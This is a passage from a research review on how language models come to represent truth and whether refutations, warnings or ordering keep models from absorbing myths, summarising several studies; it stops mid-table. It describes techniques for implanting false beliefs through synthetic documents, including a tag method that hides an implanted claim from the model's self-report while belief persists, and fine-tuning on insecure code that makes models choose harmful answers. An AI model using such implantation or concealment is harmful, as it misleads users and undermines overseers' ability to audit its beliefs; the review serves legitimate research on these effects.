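Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether co-occurrence alone could make a model represent truth. They built an artificial language in which each text has four tokens, *x y x′ y′*. *x* and *x′* are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and *y* and *y′* are attributes, such as "Paris". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct, and otherwise both are random, so the truth of the first statement predicts the truth of the second.

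Consider the loss on the last token, *y′*. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores the first statement has to give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ in every text. A model that checks the first statement can be certain in true texts and spread its probability evenly in false ones. When there are many possible attributes, checking reduces the average loss by

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log \rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

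This is the same kind of reward as the 0.36 nats for using a frame. It is largest, at 0.69 nats, when half the texts are true, and falls to about 0.056 nats when 99% are true.

The simplest version of the model has one attention layer and a normalisation step, which rescales every hidden state to the same length. The model can check a statement by comparing the attribute it has memorised for a subject with the attribute in the text. At the second subject, attention has added together contributions from the first subject and its attribute. After training, their sum is proportional to

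$$\left(\alpha_2\, e_{s(y)} - \alpha_1\, e_x\right) + \left(\beta_1\, u_{c(x)} - \beta_2\, u_y\right)$$

Here *c*(*x*) is the correct attribute of *x*, and *s*(*y*) is the subject that *y* belongs to. The vectors *e* represent tokens as inputs, and the vectors *u* represent them as predictions. The α and β coefficients are positive. If the statement is true, each bracket contains the same vector twice with opposite signs, so the terms partly cancel and the sum is shorter than after a false statement, where nothing cancels. Rescaling then enlarges the rest of the hidden state more after a true statement, which makes the model more confident about the second attribute.

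Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a fuller version, which learned its own token vectors and attention, on texts of which 99% were true. Within 1,000 batches, it had memorised the facts and gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1 even after a false first statement. Its hidden states began to separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At around the same time, the probability it gave the correct attribute fell in false texts. The separation appeared later when 99.9% of the texts were true, and not at all when every text was true. Similarly, training gives a model no incentive to learn a frame that is always present.

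The researchers saw the same two phases in small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences that followed the artificial pattern. They also tested Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, by asking it to complete facts about which languages people speak. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the hidden states in the direction that distinguishes true from false sentences tended to make the correct answer more likely again, so this direction affects the model's predictions. This fits the hypothesis, but the drop in the correct answer's probability would also occur if the model copied the unreliability of its prompt for some other reason.

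### When a falsehood sits next to a truth

In the toy language, a false statement never signals that a correct one is coming, but in a refutation it usually does. For example, the claim "Humans use only ten percent of their brains" comes before an account of how they use nearly all of them. A model that tracked only whether the last statement was false would assign the correct account a lower probability just before it appeared.

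Suppose 100 texts contain a false statement. In 80 of them, a believer follows it with another falsehood, and in the other 20, a fact-checker follows it with the truth. A model that knows only that the statement is false can predict another falsehood and be right 80% of the time. If the proportions are reversed, it should predict the truth instead. In either collection, a model that also knows whether the writer accepts the statement can always predict whether a falsehood or the truth comes next. Refutations therefore make a record of truth less useful on its own and reward the model for combining it with the frame. This is an inference from the hypothesis, since Ravfogel and colleagues had no refutations in their experiments.

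Some work on hidden states suggests that models can distinguish a myth from its refutation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes a finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler about probes, simple classifiers that detect a property in a model's hidden states. Probes trained to recognise truth in affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Truth took up two dimensions, one of which recorded whether the statement was affirmative or negated. A model with this structure could represent "humans do not use only ten percent of their brains" as a negated claim that is true. But a "not" in the same sentence is a much simpler sign of denial than a headline several paragraphs earlier. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the directions such probes find are reliable mainly for recalled facts and fail when a model has to work out intermediate results, as it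 might for a claim about statistics.

The clustering of denials in the MAVEN-Fact articles may be more relevant to refutations than to the original hypothesis. A page that has already denied one claim is more likely to deny another. A model training on a list of common myths can use this pattern to predict the next "False", and representing the page as one that rejects the claims it quotes would help it do so.

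Refutations might even help a model learn which statements are true. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that a model could use the verdicts on fact-checking sites to group true and false statements, including statements nobody has checked. They did not test this, but they did find that fine-tuning the Alpaca model on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 32% to 58%, as judged by people. Part of the gain may come from the benchmark itself, since many of its questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer.

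### Whether training gets that far

The main objection to this argument is that developers stop training after a limited number of updates, so real models don't reach the lowest possible loss. The toy transformer learned facts long before it learned when to doubt them. If a language model learned refutations in the same way, it would first learn that "ten" follows "humans use only" and later learn how the frame affects that prediction. If training stopped in between, the model would have learned the myth without the refutation.

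Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the two phases in saved copies of Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on web text. They gave each copy a fact to complete after a series of true or false statements. In the table, added uncertainty is the entropy of the model's prediction after false statements minus its entropy after true ones. The probe score measures how well a classifier could tell the two contexts apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

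| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Added uncertainty after false statements | Probe score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

The phases overlapped much more in Pythia than in the toy model, so there was no long period in which Pythia had memorised facts but was insensitive to false context. But the added uncertainty was still growing at the end of training. A refuting frame should also be easier to learn than a hidden variable, because its words are in the text and the same few phrases appear with thousands of different claims.

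A harder problem is that the model may memorise the myth in the first phase. In the toy language, the correct attribute is the most frequent one, so Ravfogel and colleagues identify truth with frequency. In real text, the most frequent number after "humans use only" may well be "ten percent", partly because refutations keep quoting it. A model that measured other statements against that association would have the hidden variable backwards for this myth. To avoid this, it would have to take account of the frames while still learning the fact, or correct the association later.

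Long training doesn't guarantee a stable result either. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved copies of OLMo 3, a family of open models, on questions where a superficial pattern gives the wrong answer. In one test, the answers to the example sums were 1, 2 and 3, but the answer to the next sum was not 4. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion and about 82% after 2.21 trillion. In another test, the examples were obviously true or false, and the questions were about surprising truths and common misconceptions. The models alternated between judging whether statements were true and judging whether they sounded true, while their training loss and ordinary benchmark scores looked stable.

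Wen and colleagues think that general methods and shallow ones learned earlier compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training may determine which wins. They ruled out some simpler explanations, such as noise from individual updates, but their own is still a conjecture. Their tests are designed to lead the model into error, whereas "It is a myth that" is a reliable cue that helps prediction on many topics. Even so, misconceptions tend to sound true, and a low average loss evidently doesn't show which method a model will use to judge them.

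The instability also affected fine-tuning. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different saved copies of the same model on insecure computer code, some became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions and others slightly less likely. The result of an experiment that fine-tunes a single model on refutations could likewise depend partly on when the model's pretraining stopped.

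## Whether labelling a claim false stops a model from believing it

A model could train on thousands of documents that open with a warning that they are false and then present a claim as fact. It would still have to predict the claim's words, so if the loss on those words teaches the myth, the model should come to endorse the claim. If the model instead learns each document as a whole, it should learn that such claims follow such warnings, and its answers to ordinary questions should stay the same.

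Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran this test as part of a larger study of synthetic document finetuning. In this method, researchers have a language model write many documents that treat a chosen claim as true, then fine-tune a model on them with the ordinary next-token loss. Without a warning that the claim is false, the model usually comes to believe it, so there is a large effect that a warning could reduce.

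### Implanting a claim

For each claim, the researchers started with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. A language model used this description to generate ideas for textbooks, news articles, academic papers and other documents, then wrote, criticised and revised the documents. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They usually implanted one claim at a time and trained only a small set of added weights.

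The main experiments covered 24 claims, which the researchers sorted by how plausible the model was likely to find them.

| Grade | Claims | Example | How it relates to what the model knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Conflicts with basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible but is technically wrong |
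| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Conceivable, but the training data contradicts it |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The United States never put its April 2025 tariff plan into effect | Concerns events later than the training data |

The grades are rough. The egregious claims include one that the Berlin Wall was an invention of Western intelligence and another that professional bakers set their ovens to 450°F for cakes, though many people would readily believe the second. The probability that the model gave to the false option in a two-choice question before training was a better predictor, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most of the tests.

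A famous myth such as the ten-percent claim is closest to the subtle claims, though it doesn't fit any grade exactly. Most of the subtle claims were invented, with fictitious discoverers and mechanisms, so the model had not already been trained on thousands of texts asserting or denying them.

### Measuring belief

The simplest test of whether a model endorsed a claim was an open question about its subject. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether the answer fitted the false version or the true one, and the researchers discarded unclear answers. Other tests never mentioned the claim. For the claim about cakes, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment.

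The researchers also tested the models under pressure. They told a model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim was true, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. In a test called Context Comparison, the model read long descriptions of the true and false versions of the world and judged which was more likely.

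When the documents carried no warning that the claims were false, most of the implanted claims passed most of these tests. Some models even argued to Claude that the false claims were true. Egregiously false claims were less robust. For example, a model trained on inverse-cube gravity used the formula to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Extra reasoning made little difference, at least in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length, which changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

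A model could in principle pass such tests by pretending to believe a claim. For comparison, the researchers took a model without the fine-tuning and prompted it to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but tended to drop the claim when told to scrutinise its own reasoning, whereas the fine-tuned models mostly kept it.

The hidden states also suggest that the models believed most of the implanted claims. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of these claims as true and the corresponding facts as false. In a stricter test, the researchers trained probes to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes identified most of the false claims, but failed to identify all of those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. A model may still believe a claim that a probe can identify, because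 the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have relied partly on that.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar pattern using a different measure of falsity in a model's internal activity. The original model's falsity score was 0.534 for a false fact and 0.007 for a true one. After training on documents that asserted the false fact, the model's score for that fact fell to 0.006, but its score for false facts implanted in other models was still 0.324. Training therefore removed the sign of falsity for that fact but not for falsehoods in general.

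The damage may extend to unrelated statements. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports probe results for two smaller Llama models trained on egregious claims. The probe's estimate of the probability that the cake claim is true rose from 0.27 to 0.80 in the 3-billion-weight model and from 0.09 to 0.47 in the 8-billion-weight model. Unrelated true and false statements also became harder to tell apart. In the larger of the two models, the gap between their average scores shrank by about 0.15. But it also shrank by 0.13 after training on mathematics problems, so much of this effect may come from training on an unfamiliar kind of text.

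None of these measurements shows what a model believes in every setting. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that a belief implanted with synthetic documents, like any other apparent belief, may be role-play or depend on context. But the tests measure endorsement much better than asking the model to complete the claim would, which is enough for the question about refutations.

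### Adding a warning to every document

Slocum and colleagues added warnings to the training documents and repeated the fine-tuning. The plainest warning described each text as "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false." A longer version also summarized the claim and pointed out which parts were false. A more conspicuous one labelled the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The researchers also tried warnings in synthetic chats and, for contrast, instructions to pretend.

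| What the training text contained | Format | Effect on belief, compared with no label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General warning | Documents | Lower for egregious claims, little or no change for the rest |
| General warning plus a list of the false parts | Documents | Lower for egregious claims, little or no change for the rest |
| "Makebelievistan" warning | Documents | No reduction except for egregious claims |
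| Warning in the user's question or in the reply | Chats | Lower for egregious claims, no change for the more plausible ones |
| Summary of the claim and an instruction to pretend it is true | Documents | Prevented for egregious claims and much lower on Context Comparison, but not prevented throughout |
| Description of the claim as false and an instruction to pretend it is true | Chats | Prevented for all grades |

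The warnings were clear enough for the model to detect. When the researchers showed it the labelled documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it detected the warning and identified the documents as false. The researchers suggest two reasons why this ability didn't protect the model from absorbing the false content. The model may not use the ability during training, or it may identify the content as false and absorb it anyway.

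Another result fits either explanation. The original Llama model rated even the unlabelled documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as the labelled ones, but training on the unlabelled documents still changed its answers.

For the plausible claims, this result is what we would expect from the argument about the loss. The warning was in the prefix of every word that followed it, and the model had learned in pretraining how people use the word "false". It still learned to give the false claim in answer to questions that contained no warning.

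The result is weaker evidence against the argument that a model learns the refutation as a whole when training rewards it for doing so. Every document about the claim carried the label, and the web pages in the mix probably contained very little about Roman concrete or a 2022 golf contract. As in the earlier example of training on refutations alone, almost nothing in this training set rewarded the model for endorsing the claim only after a warning.

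Egregious claims may have behaved differently because the model started with strong knowledge against them. It could already represent inverse-cube gravity as an error, and the warning was consistent with that. It had much less knowledge to counter 40,000 documents about an invented discovery about concrete. Slocum and colleagues don't test this explanation, and it can't be separated from the fact that belief in egregious claims was more fragile to begin with.

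The size of the training set could also hide a real effect of the warnings. With unlabelled documents, belief in the subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff was high after 10,000 documents, at least on direct questions. If a warning halved what the model learned from each document, training on 40,000 labelled documents would be like training on 20,000 unlabelled ones, and the answers to direct questions might look the same as they would without warnings. A comparison at 2,000 or 5,000 documents would be more likely to reveal the effect, since belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000.

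### Telling the model to pretend

The only kind of label that prevented belief across all the grades was a system prompt (text at the start of a chat that sets instructions for the model) that described the false world, called it false and told the model to act as if it were true. The researchers trained the model on synthetic chats that each included such a prompt, then removed the prompt before testing. The resulting model did not endorse the claims, although the replies it was trained on had supported them, just as the synthetic documents did.

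Slocum and colleagues think this worked because the instruction gave the model a role to play. On their account, training mainly changed whatever parts of the model produce role-play and had little effect on the parts that produce its normal truthful answers. Similar instructions at the top of ordinary documents were less effective, perhaps because the model has already learned to adopt a role in chats with a system prompt. In Ren's formula, the training chats and the test questions would have a low similarity *K*, so training on the chats would change the test answers little. The researchers didn't measure where in the model the updates went, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

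A simpler explanation is that the chats left the model with little to learn. Even without this training, a model told to pretend does well on direct questions about a false claim, so many of the replies in the training chats were probably close to what the model would have written. The system prompt also supplied the details of the false world, so the model could copy them. Training on words that a model already predicts confidently barely changes its weights.

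One result counts against this explanation: the longer warning also summarised the claim before the document began, yet it did little to prevent belief in the plausible claims. But if the loss covered that summary, the model could have learned the claim from it. In a separate experiment with synthetic chats, training only on the assistant's replies implanted claims less strongly than training on both the replies and the user's questions, which shows that belief depends partly on which words the loss covers.

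A researcher could separate the explanations by keeping the description of the false world in the system prompt and removing the instruction to pretend. If the model still didn't believe the false claims, the easy predictions would be enough to explain the result. If it did believe them, the instruction itself would matter.

People who write refutations rarely tell readers to pretend anything, but they do write in someone else's voice when they quote a claim. The quotation may be brief, as in a fact-check that quotes "Humans use only ten percent of their brains", or long, as in Radford's article for Snopes, which quotes Geller. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether a model treats such quotations as a role, the way it treats an instruction in a chat.

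### Fewer mentions, the same belief

Another part of the study shows that a model can learn not to mention a claim while still endorsing it. Training on synthetic documents alone made the models bring up their claim where it didn't belong. One model was trained on a false account of how Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, won approval. When asked how the regulator evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases, such a model might cite Relyvrio as an excellent example.

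Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced these mentions. The researchers then put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document and left the tag out of the loss, so the model learned what tended to follow the tag but not to produce it. Combining the tag with the web pages reduced mentions further while belief stayed strong, though mentions remained somewhat more common than in the original model. The main experiments all used this combination.

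Slocum and colleagues explain that when so many documents begin by discussing one claim, the model predicts them better if it is more inclined to discuss that claim. The tag is a better cue because it lets the model predict the claim after the tag and something else in an ordinary web page.

The model learned to make its mentions of Relyvrio depend on the tag, as the second argument describes, but it did not learn to do the same with its beliefs about the drug. The content of the training set probably explains the difference. Training on the web pages rewarded the model for not bringing up Relyvrio in unrelated text, but never required it to answer a question about Relyvrio correctly, so nothing pushed it to make its account of the drug depend on the tag too. When asked directly about the drug, the model gave the only detailed account that the fine-tuning had supplied.

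Further variations support parts of this explanation. Removing the web pages while keeping the tag made unprompted mentions more common again. When the researchers included the tag in the loss, belief weakened on some tests, especially Context Comparison and those about indirect consequences. It isn't obvious why training on a few extra tokens would have this effect. They also tried excluding other text from the loss, either the first third of each document or an invented request for the document placed before it. Some of these changes reduced mentions but also weakened belief, and the short tag gave one of the best compromises between the two.

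A model can name an implanted claim without recognizing it as false. When the researchers told models that they had recently trained on false information and asked what it might be, some named the implanted claim. They did so at similar rates when told that the information was true, so naming it reflected the claim's prominence in the model rather than a judgment that it was false. With the tag and the web pages, the models almost completely lost the ability to identify the claim.

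A test that counts how often a model repeats a myth can overestimate or underestimate how much the model believes it. A fact-checking model might constantly bring up the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, but only to deny it. Another model might never mention the myth, yet apply it when asked to estimate the effects of a head injury.

### Corrected posts about the Australian bushfires

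If labels protect a model so poorly, a writer could remove the false claim and give only the correct account. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested this with Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police said 183 people had faced legal action, including cautions, and 24 of them had been charged over deliberately lit fires.

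The researchers trained a small model on the false posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral background text. The model is named as Qwen3.5 in the main text but Qwen2.5-1.5B in the appendix. Each run used 256,000 tokens in total, including 100 passages about the fires. The false passages made up less than 2% of the total, a far smaller share than in the experiments with synthetic documents. The researchers did three runs per condition and asked each trained model 12 questions, which requested summaries, opinions or public briefings without stating the false claim.

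| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of people charged over deliberately lit fires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

Replacing the claim with the correct account largely stopped the model from telling the false story. The difference between three answers and one is too small to interpret with only three runs. The model still wasn't accurate after training on the corrected posts. It often said, as those posts did, that people were charged over deliberately lit fires, but it gave the wrong number, such as 14.

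In a further experiment, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the legal wording separately, and the wording accounted for most of the false assertions. Passages that said "arrests for arson" led to false assertions in 58% of answers when they gave the true number, 24, and in 67% when they gave 183. Passages that described charges over fires allegedly lit deliberately led to none with either number.

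This suggests that the wording of a correction may matter, since a fact-check that quotes "arrested for arson" repeats the phrase that caused the harm. But the evidence for refutations is only indirect, because the corrected posts contained no false claim to deny and so resemble the table's "correct account alone". The original data included one post that rebutted the arson story, but Tian and Rizoiu excluded it.

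They also tested whether true statements can correct a falsehood that a model has already learned. They used false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and tested models directly and in a game. In the game, a model answers yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital is among four cities, and a fixed rule uses its answers to pick one of eight cities. After heavy training on false statements, eight models preferred the false capital in 96–100% of direct tests, but the rule picked it in 3–21% of game rounds.

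Slocum and colleagues found that models applied implanted claims much more widely than this, extending them to code, estimates and indirect consequences. The variety of the training text may explain part of the gap. The training text for the smaller Qwen models in the capital experiments used only five sentence templates. When Slocum and colleagues replaced their varied documents with paraphrases of one description, belief on direct questions hardly changed, but the model applied the claim much less widely. Refutations of a famous myth are varied, so a lack of variety would not limit their effects in this way.

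Training on true statements restored models' preference for correct answers more easily than their ability to use them. In one experiment, false capitals had replaced the true ones in the earlier training text. After correction, the models preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but picked it in only 10.8% of rounds of a game, slightly below chance. Models never trained on the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same corrective training. When the earlier text had kept true statements alongside the false ones, corrected models scored 82.7%. The web is more like this mixture, since it usually contains both a myth and its correction.

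### Who denies the claim

An informal fine-tuning experiment, described in a forum post, suggested that models might discount an unsourced warning but heed an expert, as a human reader might. Simply stating that the document was false had little effect, but belief fell significantly when the text attributed the document to a known fiction writer or had a credible expert call it false. The versions were about the same length.

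However, the experiment used a single claim, and a reader objected that the model might have learned only to disbelieve that claim, not to heed denials. The experimenter agreed that this and differences in phrasing largely explained the result, and had trouble reproducing the effect with general denials. The result is little more than a reason to test more natural labels.

Slocum and colleagues varied the apparent credibility of the sources supporting a claim. Their documents cited well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none, and models' belief in the claim hardly changed. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. These results are compatible with the informal experiment, which put a famous name against a claim rather than behind it. They are evidence against a simple version of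 implicit meta-learning, the idea that models learn from ordinary training which kinds of text to trust.

### How a labelled document differs from a refutation

Refutations contain evidence against the myth, which is the biggest reason for caution in applying the results to them. In the experiments with disclaimers, the plainest warning was 16 words at the top of a document of about 500 tokens that went on to argue for the claim. Almost all of the loss came from predicting that argument. In a good fact-check on the ten-percent myth, most of the words are about brain scans, injuries and what the different parts of the brain do, so most of the loss terms train the model on the correct account.

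Slocum and colleagues revised poor drafts of synthetic documents in different ways. Models believed the false claims more when the documents agreed more closely with the description of the false world and stated its contents more directly. Making the documents look more realistic had much less effect. A refutation interrupts the false account and contradicts it, so it probably implants a claim less strongly than a labelled document of the same length, though the size of the difference is unknown.

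Labelling a claim false probably works better in pretraining than it did in this fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the model saw tens of thousands of documents about one claim in a short period, with few of the plain passages on the same subject that the web has for a famous myth.

The test would be fairer if the training data also included passages that discuss the claim's subject correctly and carry no warning. The earlier 1,000-passage example suggests that a small number might be enough. If a model trained on this mixture still endorsed the claim, a lack of such passages could no longer explain why the warnings failed.

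## Whether the myth or the correction comes first

Slocum and colleagues put each warning at the top of its document, but many fact-checks state the claim before giving the verdict. The order determines which words a model can use to predict the myth and what it learns to predict after it. These two effects don't always favour the same order.

### One token in three orders

In the earlier worked example, the model gave "ten" a probability of 0.20 after "Humans use only". The table compares that figure with invented figures for two other orders.

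| Order | Text before "ten" | Probability of "ten" | Loss | Gradient on the logit of "ten" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myth-first | "Humans use only" | 0.20 | 1.61 | −0.80 |
| Frame-first | "It is a myth that humans use only" | 0.60 | 0.51 | −0.40 |
| Fact-first, no frame | "People use nearly all of their brains over a day. Humans use only" | 0.05 | 3.00 | −0.95 |

The frame makes the myth easier to guess, so the push towards "ten" is half as strong as in the myth-first order. The frame should also make the prefix less like an ordinary passage about the brain, which should limit how far the update spreads.

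A correct account without a frame has the opposite effect. It makes the myth more surprising, so the gradient is more than twice the frame-first one. Putting the facts first therefore gives the strongest push towards the myth at this one token, even though it seems like the careful way to write a correction.

Few writers would follow a correct account with a bare statement of the myth. An introductory phrase such as "The old saying that" makes "ten" more likely again. The worrying case is a correct account followed by a quotation with no introduction, such as a pull quote or an embedded social media post.

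Even the fact-first figure of 0.05 is fifty times the threshold below which Sun and colleagues saw words spread into unrelated contexts. A fact-check of a new rumour could contain a word below that threshold if it opens with the facts and then names an unlikely culprit.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2020) measured something close to this surprise in *Misinformation Has High Perplexity*. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on scientific and news text about COVID-19, which was too recent to be in its original training data, and measured its perplexity on true and false claims. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a high value means the model gave the text a low probability. Four false claims they list had perplexities between 146 and 556, and four true ones between 5.8 and 8.4. These correspond to losses of about 5 to 6.3 per token for the false claims and about 2 for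 the true ones. In another of their examples, the model gives "information" a probability of 0.7 after "5G communication transmits", and "COVID-19" a probability of 0.0002.

The listed claims make the method look better than it was. When Lee and colleagues used a perplexity threshold to classify full sets of claims, they got 75.4% of 142 scientific claims and 74.4% of 340 political ones right. Labeling every claim false would have been right for 71% of the scientific claims and 77% of the political ones. The true examples listed also use stock public-health phrases ("fever, tiredness, and dry cough"), which are easy to predict whether or not the claim is true.

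The researchers fine-tuned the model on the evidence instead of putting it in the prefix, so the study supports the direction of the fact-first effect but provides little evidence of its size. They also removed any evidence sentence identical to the claim being tested. If they had left such quotations in, the model would have trained on the false claims too, and those claims' perplexity would probably have fallen.

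### When nothing gives the refutation away

In the earlier example of 1,000 passages, 300 were refutations that opened with a frame. Suppose these 300 instead state the myth first and then deny it, and the text before the myth is the same in all 1,000 passages. As before, 285 of the refutations and 70 of the 700 plain passages continue with the myth.

The best possible model now has to give the myth a probability of 0.355 every time, instead of 0.95 in the refutations and 0.10 in the plain passages. A larger model or longer training wouldn't help, because nothing in the prefix distinguishes the two kinds of passage.

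The best model has the same total loss whether the myth or the correction comes first. It has to predict two facts, whether the passage is a refutation and whether it gives the myth, and by the chain rule the losses on these two predictions add up to the same total in either order.

| Average loss per passage, in nats | Frame-first | Myth-first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting whether the passage gives the myth | 0.29 | 0.65 |
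| Predicting whether the passage is a refutation | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When the frame comes first, most of the loss falls on the frame, and the myth then adds little. When the myth comes first, its loss is high, but the denial adds little because 285 of the 355 passages that give the myth go on to deny it.

Starting from the shared prefix, a model that matched the myth-first collection would state the myth in 35.5% of its passages and go on to deny it in 28.5%, so only 7% would leave it uncorrected. That low figure depends on the model reaching the denial. A developer who limits answers to a few words would cut the denial off, and a researcher who scores only the probability of "ten percent" after a prompt would not measure it.

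Real refutations are usually easier to recognize. A page may have "Fact check" as its heading, the name of a fact-checking site at the top, or "Claim:" in front of the myth. Suppose that 240 of the 300 refutations have one of these cues and none of the plain passages do. After a cue, the best probability for the myth is 0.95 again. Without one, 57 refutations and 70 plain passages out of 760 continue with the myth, which gives 0.17. Cues in four fifths of the refutations therefore remove most of the increase from 0.10 to 0.355 for passages without a cue, provided that the cues are kept in the training data.

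A heading like "Fact check" indicates that a claim is under examination, not that it is false. Of the 340 claims that Lee and colleagues took from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, 77 had ratings of "half true" or better. The heading can therefore be an excellent cue that a doubtful claim comes next but a much weaker cue to the verdict, whereas "It is a myth that" signals both.

### From the claim to the verdict

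Myth-first text is good training for a different task, rejecting a claim that is already in the context. A model has to do this when a question begins "Is it true that" or when a user mentions the myth in passing as if it were true.

An open question, such as "How much of the brain does a person use in a day?", contains none of the myth's distinctive words. If every training document that gives the right answer states the myth first, the model has learned to produce "nearly all" only when the myth is already in its context, and it may not be able to produce that answer without the myth.

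In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) give striking evidence that models can fail at this kind of transfer. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, always with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest model gave the right name for a description in 96.7% of new questions, but the right description for a name in only 0.1%. When the name came first, it gave the right description for a name 50.0% of the time and the right name for a description 0.0% of the time. In that last case, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

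More paraphrases, larger models and extra facts in both orders did not help. Order also mattered for instructions. Llama models followed instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer" more than 80% of the time, but less than 7% of the time when the answer came before the question. Models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, however, so the failure was in what they had learned from training, not in their ability to infer one order from the other.

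If refutations work the same way, the frame-first order also has a weakness. "It is a myth that humans use only ten percent of their brains" trains a model to predict the claim after the word "myth". If the text ended there, it would not train the model to predict "false" after the claim. A model trained only on text like this might list the claim when asked for common myths about the brain but fail to object when a user relies on it, while a model trained only on myth-first text might object to the claim but be unable to list it when asked for myths. Good refutations often avoid both problems by saying that the claim is false both before and after stating it.

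This comparison has limits. Nothing about Daphne Barrington lets a reader work out what she directed, but a model that knows some neuroscience has other reasons to reject the ten-percent claim, and it can use them directly when the claim is in the prompt.

### Why order matters inside the network

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) found the same asymmetry without any fine-tuning. An influence function estimates how much a given training text would change the probability of a given answer. One test sentence was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", with the name as the answer. Training texts that described the office and then gave the name had consistently high influence, even when reworded. Texts that gave the name first had less influence. Deleting the description from one of these name-first texts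 didn't change its influence, so that influence seems to have come from the name itself and not from the name's link to the office.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that order matters because of how a network processes text through its layers. It starts building its representation of words it has already read in the lowest layers, and works out the next word in the top layers. Predicting the name "Zorald Pfaff" therefore involves different weights from representing it once it has been read, and an update to one set doesn't directly change the other. On this account, a frame-first refutation would mostly train the top layers to produce "ten percent", while the denial in a myth-first one would train the lower layers to represent the claim so that "false" follows. They warn that influence functions describe the effect of small changes around a finished model, so the method could miss ways that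 full training lets a model learn a fact in one order and use it in the other.

The reversal curse is evidently not a fixed limit of models that read from left to right. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added seemingly useless sentences to the training data, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". This raised a 1-billion-weight model's success on reversed questions from near zero to as much as 50%, with no reversed facts in the training data. They also prove a version of the result for a one-layer transformer. After training on forward facts alone, the model gives every candidate name the same score when it answers a reversed question. The extra sentences break the tie in favour of the right name. The proof assumes that the model represents opposite relations, such as "husband" and "wife", as opposite directions,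 which may not fit "claim" and "verdict" well. Still, the web has plenty of incidental text about famous myths, and some of it may have the same effect as the extra sentences.

### A marker before or after the claim

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) varied the position of a sign that a statement is unreliable, which none of the experiments above did. It used artificial definitions, each with a tag (T), an alias (A) and an entity (E). For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. The tags are random strings. In the first stage of training, one tag marks definitions that agree with a set of questions and answers, and another marks definitions that conflict with them. The researchers then train the model on new definitions and test whether it absorbs those with the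 reliable tag more than those with the unreliable one.

The experiment tested all six orders of tag, alias and entity on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The most direct test question, "What is the name of xyz?", asks for the entity. The table pairs each order with the kind of refutation it most resembles.

| Order in the definition | Similar refutation | Did the tag affect absorption? |
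| --- | --- | --- |
| Tag, alias, entity | "It is a myth that humans use only ten percent" | Yes |
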